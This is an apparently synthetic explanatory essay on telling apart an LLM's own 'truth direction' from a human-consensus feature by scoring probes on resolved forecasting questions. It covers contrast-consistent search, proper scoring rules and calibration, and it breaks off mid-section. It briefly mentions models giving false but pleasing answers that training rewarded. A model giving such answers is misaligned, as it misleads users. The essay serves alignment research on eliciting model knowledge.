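# How many resolved questions it takes to tell apart two closely matching candidates for what an AI model believes

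## The choice between two candidates that mostly agree

A large language model learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing. Predicting text well requires a lot of information about the world, and not all of it reaches the model's answers. A model may repeat a common misconception because people often write it, or give a false answer because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Researchers have therefore tried to determine from the numbers inside the model whether it treats a statement as true. This is usually called the model's "belief", though the word can be meant in a modest sense. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information that a model's weights encode.

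A search of this kind can find more than one *truth candidate*, meaning a feature or probe whose output might be the model's own judgment of whether a statement is true. One candidate might track that judgment, while another, a *consensus candidate*, tracks what well-informed people would say about the statement. Informed people are usually right, so the two candidates give the same answer most of the time, and both score well on questions with known answers.

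One way to choose between them is to ask both about matters that nobody can settle yet, then compare their accuracy once the answers are known. No experiment found so far has run this test on features inside a model, so most of the evidence on how many questions it takes comes from research comparing forecasters.

### How a probe finds a truth-like direction

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list may contain several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, so that it looks like a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction".

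Researchers usually set the probe's weights by training it on statements that people have labeled true or false. This works as long as people know the answers. When they don't, a probe trained on their labels would learn to reproduce human opinion, including its mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that trains the probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a property that most features other than truth lack.

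1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each. From every "Yes" text subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word.
3. Apply the probe to both. This gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true.
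4. Adjust the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. The second term penalizes hedging, since otherwise a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a loss of zero. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.45. To answer a question, the trained probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

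The loss stays the same if every answer flips, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that scored better on the test questions, so even this method, as they ran it, needed one bit of outside information. They also outlined how statements joined by "and" could settle the choice without labels.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets. The probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, excluding one model that had already trained on most of the test material. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their tendency to favor one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another experiment put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. In the model UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe still scored 83.8%. That is fair evidence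 that the probe picks up something besides what the model is about to output. But the datasets covered things like the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories, where people know the answers, so a feature that follows the truth and one that follows informed human opinion would get the same score.

The loss also doesn't favor the truth over informed opinion. If informed people would give "Yes" a probability of 0.9, they would give "No" a probability of 0.1, so their opinion passes the negation test as well as the truth does. We should also expect a model that learns from human writing to represent what people would say. In *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues worried that the method might recover the beliefs of a character the model is simulating, the beliefs of a particular human,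 or humanity's scientific consensus.

### Burns's estimate of what remains to settle

Collin Burns took up this problem in December 2022. Burns guessed that the models of the time had little more than a feature for "what a human would say is true", and that a future model with more knowledge than any human would also have a feature for what the model itself takes to be true. Burns's argument for telling the two features apart relied on four hypotheses.

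The first hypothesis was that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Computing whether a claim is true, and whether a human would think so, may help the model process a question. Computing whether Bill Gates would think so would rarely help, unless the prompt required it. The second hypothesis was that researchers can list these features by finding one, then searching for another that also has a low loss but does not correlate with the first, and so on. The third was that the model's own belief is on the list, and the fourth was that researchers can pick it out without any labels.

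Burns measured the remaining work in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely candidates, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates that can be told apart. Burns usually imagined 1 to 3 bits left at this stage, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

### How many candidates there are

Farquhar and colleagues disagreed with the first hypothesis. They argued that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and that models have room for a great many features. They also proved that the consistency test excludes much less than it seems to. For any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, a probe can output h for the "Yes" version and 1 −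 h for the "No" version. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even if h is unrelated to truth.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple linear probe can express them, so the team ran experiments. In one, with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler label-free methods sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did contrast-consistent search in a substantial share of its runs. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and gave her randomly chosen verdict on each review. The probes then predicted Alice's verdict, which is close to a consensus candidate, though the team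 notes that the probes may only have detected whether the two verdicts in the text matched.

Their third experiment bears most directly on candidates that mostly agree. The task was to name the topic of a short text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on the other topics. The same method on the same data therefore produced two kinds of probe that could be told apart only by their answers on the company texts.

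Fabien Roger tested Burns's second hypothesis on real activations in 2023. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained a probe, then trained another at right angles to the first, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy dropped only slightly; in UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Since combinations of these probes often work too, Roger concluded that singling out the right direction would take at least 20 bits. Burns replied that directions count separately only if they function differently. If 20 directions sort statements into the same two groups, they amount to one feature, and many planes can always divide two well-separated groups of points.

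A critic of Burns's estimate went further by constructing a case where a model stores each fact along its own axis and the fact's negation at the opposite point. Any choice of signs then gives a direction that passes the negation test, so d axes give 2^d such directions. The reply was that a model cannot compute more distinct features than its parameters have room for, a number that grows roughly with the square of d. The two sides disagreed partly because one was counting directions that pass a test and the other was counting features that the model computes.

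Burns's way of counting is the right one for a test by outcomes. Two directions that give the same probability on every question will always get the same score, so there is no need to choose between them. But 20 probes with similar accuracy may still make mistakes on different questions, and Roger's experiment did not measure how often their answers differed. More recent work makes a single truth direction look less likely, but does not establish how many there are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports some directions that work across many kinds of truth, some that work for only one kind, and some that work for a few. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction depends on the layer, whether the task calls for facts or reasoning, and the instructions in the prompt. Anyone listing candidates would first have to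 decide where to look, and each extra candidate raises the number of questions needed.

### Choosing without labels

Burns proposed settling the remaining bits without waiting for any answers. People know less than a superhuman model would, so there should be questions that only the model can answer. On those, the consensus candidate should stay near 50/50, because a human would say "I don't know", while the model's own belief should be a confident yes or no. One objection was that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the facts. Burns answered that the tester can choose questions on which people have no real opinion.

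Other label-free checks are possible. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on eliciting what a model knows, describe recognizing a "human simulator" by its resemblance to a second model known to predict human behavior. Hänni and colleagues suggested training probes on the supposed beliefs of simulated characters, using North Korean state news as an example, to learn how a model represents beliefs that aren't its own.

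The 50/50 check depends on a candidate's confidence reflecting what the model knows, and recent evidence on this is discouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on a mix of solutions to school mathematics problems and political value statements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and noncommittal about the politics. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but none that worked without labels for the task was much more confident about the mathematics than about the politics. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Value statements differ from hard factual questions, and the model tested, Llama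 3.1 70B, was well behind the frontier. Still, if a candidate can be confident about statements with no correct answer, its confidence is poor evidence that it represents what the model knows.

The same study found that these methods tend to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. Given a prompt about whether public statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use label-free methods when they have no answers to check against.

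### Waiting for the answers

Resolved questions supply the missing check. A *resolved question* is one whose correct answer was unknown when the candidates answered it but has since been established. The closest suggestion came from a reader of Burns's argument, who proposed collecting undecided scientific statements that should be settled fairly soon and using contrast-consistent search to predict whether they are true. The reader wanted to test whether the method recovers knowledge that humans lack, and did not discuss choosing between candidates.

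Using outcomes to identify the model's own belief assumes that the model knows more than informed people do about the questions asked. Outcomes show which candidate follows the truth more closely, and with a weaker model, that would be the consensus candidate.

Forecasting research already has methods for posing and scoring questions about future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces a forecasting benchmark for language models that uses claims such as "The Boston Celtics will win the 2025 NBA Championship". Each claim must resolve to yes or no, and the models give their probabilities beforehand and are scored once the outcome is known. It is also possible to produce many such questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that generated 1,499 of them automatically and resolved them several months later.

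A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Squaring the distance makes the rule proper. The expected penalty is then 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

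That squared distance is the *Brier score*. The other common proper scoring rule, the *log score*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both. The table gives the scores for three forecasts.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
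|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The scoring rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

The better candidate will sometimes have the worse score, because unlikely things happen. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) illustrates how low power can be with a 50-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and a noisy one whose results differ by 6.5%. The noisy forecaster wins 24% of the time. A test that required a clear margin of victory would miss the difference even more often.

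### One bit is not one question

Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, but one resolved question is guaranteed to provide it only if the candidates give opposite answers with complete certainty. If both give a probability of 0.85, they get the same score whatever happens, so the outcome doesn't help choose between them. If one gives 0.85 and the other 0.82, the outcome shifts the odds between them slightly, by an amount that depends on the two probabilities.

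In the experiment with Alice, the researchers made half of the texts about companies, so the difference between the two kinds of probe showed immediately. If the texts had covered only animals and films, thousands of questions would not have revealed it. For a consensus candidate, the equivalent of the company texts is questions on subjects where informed people are mistaken. Nobody can list those subjects in advance, because people who knew they were mistaken would change their minds. If the two candidates give opposite answers on 5 questions in 100, the other 95 do little or nothing to tell them apart, and the more accurate candidate can still score worse on those 5 by chance.

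## What one resolved question can show

Resolved questions on which informed people were right can help choose between two candidates that nearly always agree, provided the candidates give probabilities. If the candidates answer only yes or no, roughly speaking only questions on which informed people were wrong can help, so most resolved questions are useless for the purpose. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes a similar claim about its benchmark, which compares the forecasts of AI agents with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. To beat the market, it says, an agent must be "correct precisely where the crowd is wrong".

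Of the two truth candidates, A might be the model's own belief. B is a consensus candidate, which for simplicity is assumed to match the *human consensus forecast* exactly. That forecast is the probability that a prediction market, a crowd or a panel of forecasters gave before anyone knew the answer.

### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose first that both candidates answer only yes or no. Then only a *discordant question*, one on which they give opposite answers, can tell them apart, because exactly one of them is right. The table shows how 100 questions might turn out.

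| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 88 | 3 |
| **A wrong** | 2 | 7 |

A answers 91 questions correctly and B answers 90. The difference comes from the five discordant questions, which only one of them answers correctly. A gets three of these right and B gets two. The consensus is wrong on ten questions, but seven of those don't help tell A and B apart, because A makes the same mistake.

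A can outscore B only on questions B gets wrong, so the claim holds for evidence in A's favor. But the two questions that the consensus got right and A got wrong are also informative, because they favor B.

### The Brier difference

Converting probabilities to yes-or-no answers discards information. The zero-one score gives a point to any forecast on the correct side of 50%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because other forecasts can tie with the honest one. For example, someone who believes an event has a 90% chance expects the same score from reporting 60%. The zero-one score therefore can't separate a candidate that gives 90% from one that gives 80%. The Brier and log scores can, because they are strictly proper.

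Write q for A's probability of "yes", q′ for B's, and X for the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The *Brier difference* is B's Brier score minus A's, so a positive number favors A:

(X − q′)² − (X − q)² = (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X)

Multiplying out the squares on the left side gives q′² − q² − 2X(q′ − q), because the X² terms cancel. Factoring out q′ − q then gives the right side. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), MacKay uses this formula to separate luck from skill in a football prediction tournament.

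Let p be the true chance of "yes". Since X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its average is p, and the average Brier difference is

(q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2p) = (q′ − p)² − (q − p)²

This is B's squared distance from the true chance minus A's. If A matches the true chance exactly, p = q and the average is (q′ − q)², or δ², where δ is the size of the *disagreement* between the candidates. If B matches it exactly, the average is −δ².

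Nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, but *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) shows that two forecasters can be compared without knowing it. If the true chance is p, a forecaster's average Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and p, plus p(1 − p), which reflects the unpredictability of the event. The p(1 − p) term is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The score difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of how much closer one forecaster is to the true chance, measured in squared distance.

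It is also a noisy estimate. The only random part of the Brier difference is −2X(q′ − q). X has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying it by 2δ multiplies that variance by 4δ², so the Brier difference has variance 4p(1 − p)δ². If A is right, this is 4q(1 − q)δ². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the same expression for an agent competing with the market. They point out that if the agent copies the market price, the variance is zero and the difference gives no information about the agent's skill.

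Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the standard deviation on one question is at most δ. Suppose the true chance is 50%, A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.6. A's average advantage is 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large, so one question with a small disagreement is weak evidence. Doubling the disagreement quadruples the average advantage but only doubles the standard deviation, so one large disagreement provides as much evidence as several small ones.

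Every question with δ above zero still carries some information, because the two candidates' Brier scores differ whichever way it resolves. The factor q′ + q − 2X is zero only if both candidates gave 0 and the answer was "no", or both gave 1 and the answer was "yes", and in both cases δ is zero.

### One question worked through

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill this year. A gives this a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.8, so the bill is likely to pass under both.

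| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Brier difference | Ratio of probabilities, A to B | Weight of evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | +0.118 nats |
| No | 0.81 | 0.64 | −0.17 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 | −0.693 nats |

The *weight of evidence* is the natural logarithm of the ratio in the fifth column, measured in nats. By Bayes' rule, a tester updates the odds that A, rather than B, gives the true probabilities by multiplying them by this ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the tester can add up the evidence from separate questions. A total of 3 nats corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. The weight of evidence for A is also B's log score minus A's.

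If A and B were equally likely to begin with, a "yes" raises the probability of A from 50% to 53%, and a "no" lowers it to 33%. It takes almost six "yes" results to make up for one "no". But if A is right, "yes" comes up nine times as often as "no", and the average is

0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.037 nats

in favor of A. That is about one-eightieth of 3 nats. If B is right, the average is 0.044 nats in favor of B. The Brier difference behaves in the same way. If A is right, its average is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01, which is δ², and its standard deviation is 0.06.

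The example contradicts the original claim whether the bill passes or fails. If it passes, the evidence favors A, which was more confident, even though the consensus leaned the right way. If it fails, the consensus leaned the wrong way, but the evidence favors B because A was even more confident in the wrong answer. *Foresight Arena* gives a similar example in which the market gives an event a 60% chance, an agent gives it 80%, and it happens. The agent's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the agent gains 0.12 even though the crowd also leaned toward the correct answer.

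Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that when the same pair of forecasts recurs, only the number of "yes" outcomes matters. If A forecasts 0.9 and B forecasts 0.8, nine "yes" results in ten multiply the odds for A by 1.44, while eight in ten multiply them by 0.64. Choosing between A and B on such questions amounts to finding out whether the events happen closer to 90% or 80% of the time. Each outcome adds some evidence, but no single one can settle that.

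The next table shows how quickly the information grows with the size of the disagreement. The last two columns assume that A gives the true chance.

| A | B | Disagreement δ | Average Brier difference | Average weight of evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.003 nats |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.037 nats |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.37 nats |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.76 nats |

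Burns's 50/50 check relies on questions like the one in the third row. Answering 50/50 is not a mistake in the ordinary sense, but this question still carries ten times as much information on average as the one about the bill. When candidates mostly agree, many questions will be like those in the first two rows and few will be like the last.

### Surprises and consensus errors

People may call a probability forecast "wrong" in two senses. A *surprising resolution* is an outcome to which the human consensus forecast gave a low probability. A *consensus error* is a consensus forecast that was far from the true chance. One resolved question is enough to identify a surprising resolution, but not a consensus error.

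*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated crowd gives 95% to each of 1,000 events, about 50 of them will fail to happen. Each of those 50 is a surprise, but the crowd was not wrong to say 95%. If all 1,000 had happened, that would suggest the crowd's forecasts were too low.

Conversely, the consensus can be far from the truth even if it never gives a low probability to what happens. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days when the second forecaster says 50%. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Each day's weather favors the first forecaster by exactly one bit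 (about 0.69 nats), even though the second never gives the outcome less than 50%.

The second forecaster may have done as well as possible without knowing the pattern. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call a forecast ideal relative to some body of information if it makes the best possible use of that information. A human consensus can be ideal relative to what people know and still be far from a better-informed model's forecast. Whether people reasoned badly or lacked a fact doesn't matter for choosing between candidates, because the Brier difference measures only how far each candidate was from the chance that the fuller information supports.

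An outcome that was unlikely under the consensus forecast can raise the odds for A, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on A's own forecast. Suppose the consensus gave an event 95% and it did not happen. If A also gave 95%, the odds don't change. If A gave 97%, it had put 0.03 on what happened, compared with the consensus's 0.05, so the odds for A are multiplied by 0.6. If A gave 60%, it had put 0.40 on what happened, so the odds for A are multiplied by eight, an increase of 2.1 nats in the log odds.

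In the last case, the question would have been informative even if the event had happened, because the odds for A would have been multiplied by 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63. If the consensus is right about such questions, the event will happen 95% of the time, and these small decreases in A's odds will soon outweigh the occasional large increase. If A is right, the event will not happen 40% of the time, and the log odds for A will rise by an average of 0.56 nats per question.

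So the claim needs correcting. A resolved question is informative to the extent that the candidates disagreed about it, while the error in the consensus limits how much A can gain. A's average advantage is (q′ − p)² − (q − p)², which is at most (q′ − p)², the squared distance between the consensus and the true chance. Where the consensus is nearly right, A can gain almost nothing on average but can still lose a lot by disagreeing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov are right that if A disagrees strongly with the consensus and A's probability is the true one, the consensus must have been far from the truth.

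The corrected version is also easier to use, because a tester can measure disagreement as soon as both candidates have answered but cannot know in advance where the consensus is mistaken. Waiting until the questions resolve and scoring only the surprises does not solve this problem, because it rewards a candidate for predicting surprises too often.

### Where each scoring rule is most sensitive

On a single yes-or-no question, the candidate that gave more probability to what happened always has both the better Brier score and the better log score. This is a good reason to use yes-or-no questions, because the two scores can disagree when there are more than two possible results. In MacKay's example, one forecaster gives a win, a draw and a loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the second forecaster has the better log score but the worse Brier score,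 because it put all of the other 45% on a draw.

The rules differ in how large they make each difference, so which candidate has the better total over many questions can depend on the rule. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, makes the contrast clearer. It is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and higher is better. The table shows the average loss from an error of 0.1 at three places on the probability scale.

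| True chance | Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.006 |

The three scores use different scales, so only the change down each column is meaningful. The Brier score's penalty for an error of 0.1 is the same at every probability. The log score's penalty is four times as large near certainty as at 50%, and the spherical score's is less than half as large. MacKay suggests that the spherical score might suit finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased. If two candidates both track mostly settled matters, many of their differences may be between forecasts like 0.95 and 0.99, where the log score is the most sensitive of the three.

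The rules also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to caution. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) compares forecasts that miss the true chance by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true chance is 0.8, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same average Brier score. The more cautious forecast, 0.7, has the better average log score, while 0.9 has the better average spherical score. Neither candidate is likely to give exactly the true chances, so if A is somewhat too confident and B is somewhat too cautious, the choice of rule could decide which one scores better.

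Two proper scoring rules can rank the same pair of language models in opposite orders. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to forecast news events, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each copy. They then tested the copies on 965 questions held out of training. Lower is better on both the Brier score and the log score. The copy trained with the Brier score had the better Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the copy trained with the log score, but the log-trained copy had the better log score, 0.5132 against 0.5185. The gaps are tiny and the comparison used one training run per rule, so it doesn't establish that either copy is the better forecaster. But the two rules could easily disagree about two closely matching candidates as well, and a tester who hadn't chosen a rule beforehand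 could then decide the winner by choosing the rule afterward.

### Likelihood or the Brier score

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that testers should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10, and one forecaster always gives it 0 while another always gives it 1/4. The first forecaster is off by 0.10 and the second by 0.15, so the first gets a better Brier score, by 1/80 on average. Jewson finds this absurd, because the first forecaster declared impossible something that happens one time in ten, while the second gave a fairly low probability to something fairly unlikely. Serafini and colleagues note that for any event with a true chance below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast of more than twice the true chance.

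Jewson would instead compare likelihoods. A forecaster's likelihood is the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes. If the questions are independent, this is the product of the probabilities they gave to each outcome. The log of the likelihood is the total log score with the sign reversed, so choosing the higher likelihood is the same as choosing the lower log score. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, their likelihood is zero and stays zero however well they forecast later questions.

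The example is a little less decisive than Jewson suggests. Until the event happens, the forecaster who always gives zero also has the higher likelihood. With a true chance of 1 in 10, there is a 35% chance that ten questions will pass without the event. Once it happens, that forecaster's likelihood drops to zero and stays there, whereas their Brier score remains the better one however many questions there are.

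A theoretical argument also supports the log score. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if one of two forecasts gives the true probabilities, the most powerful test between them compares their likelihoods. No other test with the same chance of wrongly rejecting the first forecast has a better chance of detecting that the second is true. Lerch and colleagues use this to explain why, in their simulations, a test based on ordinary log scores generally did at least as well as tests based on scores that emphasize extreme outcomes. They add that the test loses little power if neither forecast is exactly right but one is close, which is reassuring because features inside a model will at best be close to the truth.

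In a simple earthquake example, the log score had a modest advantage over the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 places with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake each, and compared the correct forecast with one that gave a third of that chance. They counted a result as a preference only when the confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. The log score led to the correct preference 30% of the time and the Brier score 21% of the time. When the lower forecast was the correct one, each score did so about 15% of the time.

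The main objection to the log score is that one confident miss can decide the comparison. Suppose A gives an event 0.001, B gives it 0.05, and it happens. The weight of evidence is 3.9 nats in favor of B, or odds of 50 to 1, which would cancel A's average gain from more than 100 questions like the one about the bill. Under the Brier score, the same miss makes A's score worse than B's by only 0.096, about as much as A gains from ten questions like the one about the bill. Serafini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a few observations can unduly influence likelihood ratios. MacKay's tournament switched to log scores after 2014, and some players who forecast with complete certainty toward the end finished with minus infinity.

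Whether this is a fault depends on what the 0.001 meant. If it was A's real probability, the miss is strong evidence against A, and the log score should count it heavily. But training may have pushed a probe's output toward 0 or 1, as the hedging penalty in contrast-consistent search does. The probe could then give 0.001 when the model is only fairly sure, and using the log score would lead us to reject a good candidate because of how the probe was scaled.

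Limiting extreme forecasts reduces the danger. Turtel and colleagues raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered every one above 0.999 to 0.999, so no forecast could have a log score worse than about 6.9. A limit of 0.01 would reduce the miss in the example from 3.9 nats to 1.6, but with that limit the score would no longer distinguish a justified 0.999 from a 0.99.

Both *Foresight Arena* and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* use the Brier score, which is reasonable for ranking many AI forecasters whose worst mistakes are hard to predict. The log score is the better main measure for choosing between two candidates, because the difference between their total log scores converts directly into the odds between them. The tester should set the limit on extreme probabilities before any answers arrive, and calculate the Brier score as well. If the two scores favor different candidates, a few extreme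 forecasts may be deciding the result, and the tester should wait for more questions to resolve before choosing.

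## Making the candidates' answers comparable

The Brier difference and the weight of evidence both treat a candidate's output as a probability. This is reasonable for a market price or a human forecast. A probe's output can be converted to a probability scale, but the conversion doesn't ensure that statements with an output of 0.9 are true nine times in ten. One candidate may therefore score better than another only because its scale happens to suit the questions, even if both carry the same information.

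### An output without a fixed scale

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without comparing its outputs with how often the statements are true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that the confidence of a linear probe trained this way depends only on the size of its weights. Suppose the weighted total for a statement is 1, which the probe converts to 0.73. Doubling every weight would raise the total to 2 and the output to 0.88. The probe's direction and yes-or-no answers would stay the same, but its Brier score would change.

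Training on labels doesn't guarantee a meaningful scale either. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes on four small models to recognize correct answers to medical exam questions. They sorted the probes' outputs into ten bins, compared the mean output in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct, and averaged the gaps. This calibration error was 0.341 on average, which is very large. Yet the probes ranked answers fairly well. On questions written in the style used for training, a correct answer got a higher output than an incorrect one about 78% of the time. This ranking measure, called AUROC, is 50% for guessing and doesn't change when the scale is stretched or shifted.

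Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, took a model trained for forecasting and compared the confidence it stated in its answers with the output of a probe of its internals, trained to predict whether those answers would prove right. On 3,020 answers to resolved questions, the two were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.758 for the stated confidence and 0.756 for the probe). They differed almost entirely in scale, with a calibration error of 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A Brier comparison would therefore tend to favor the probe, despite the nearly equal AUROCs.

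### Separating calibration from knowledge

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. Sort N forecasts into bins so that the forecasts in each bin are equal. Bin k contains n_k forecasts of p_k, and a share o_k of its questions resolve "yes". The share for all the questions together is o. Then

Brier score = o(1 − o) + Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)²

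The first term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the questions. The second, *reliability*, measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened, so a low value is good, despite the name. The third, *resolution*, measures how well the forecaster separates questions that are likely to resolve "yes" from those that aren't. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability has a resolution of zero.

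When two candidates answer the same questions, the uncertainty terms in their Brier scores cancel. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the difference between the scores is then the gain in resolution plus the difference in reliability. The gain in resolution is what matters for choosing between truth candidates.

Suppose 100 questions resolve, half of them "yes". A and B each rate 50 as likely and 50 as unlikely. Of the questions A rates as likely, 40 resolve "yes", and of those B rates as likely, 38 do. B's probabilities match how often the questions in its two groups resolve "yes", but A is overconfident.

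| | Outputs | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0676 | 0.1824 |
| A | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0324 | 0.0900 | 0.1924 |
| A with a corrected scale | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |

A has the better information but the worse Brier score, because its overconfidence worsens the score by more than its extra resolution improves it. Correcting the scale gives A the better Brier score. The effect on the log score is even larger. Over the 100 questions, the original outputs favor B by 25 nats, or odds of more than 50 billion to 1, while the corrected outputs favor A by 5 nats, or about 160 to 1. Even enormous odds can therefore be misleading when they are calculated from raw outputs.

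*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the decomposition alongside Brier differences to compare language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. With far fewer questions, the decomposition is too noisy to decide between close candidates. If 100 questions are spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone adds about 0.017 to the reliability term of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, more than the average Brier difference of 0.01 that a disagreement of 0.1 produces. The decomposition can show that scale is a problem, but the tester still has to correct it.

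### Recalibrating both candidates

The most common correction is Platt scaling, which replaces an output q with

σ(a · logit(q) + b)

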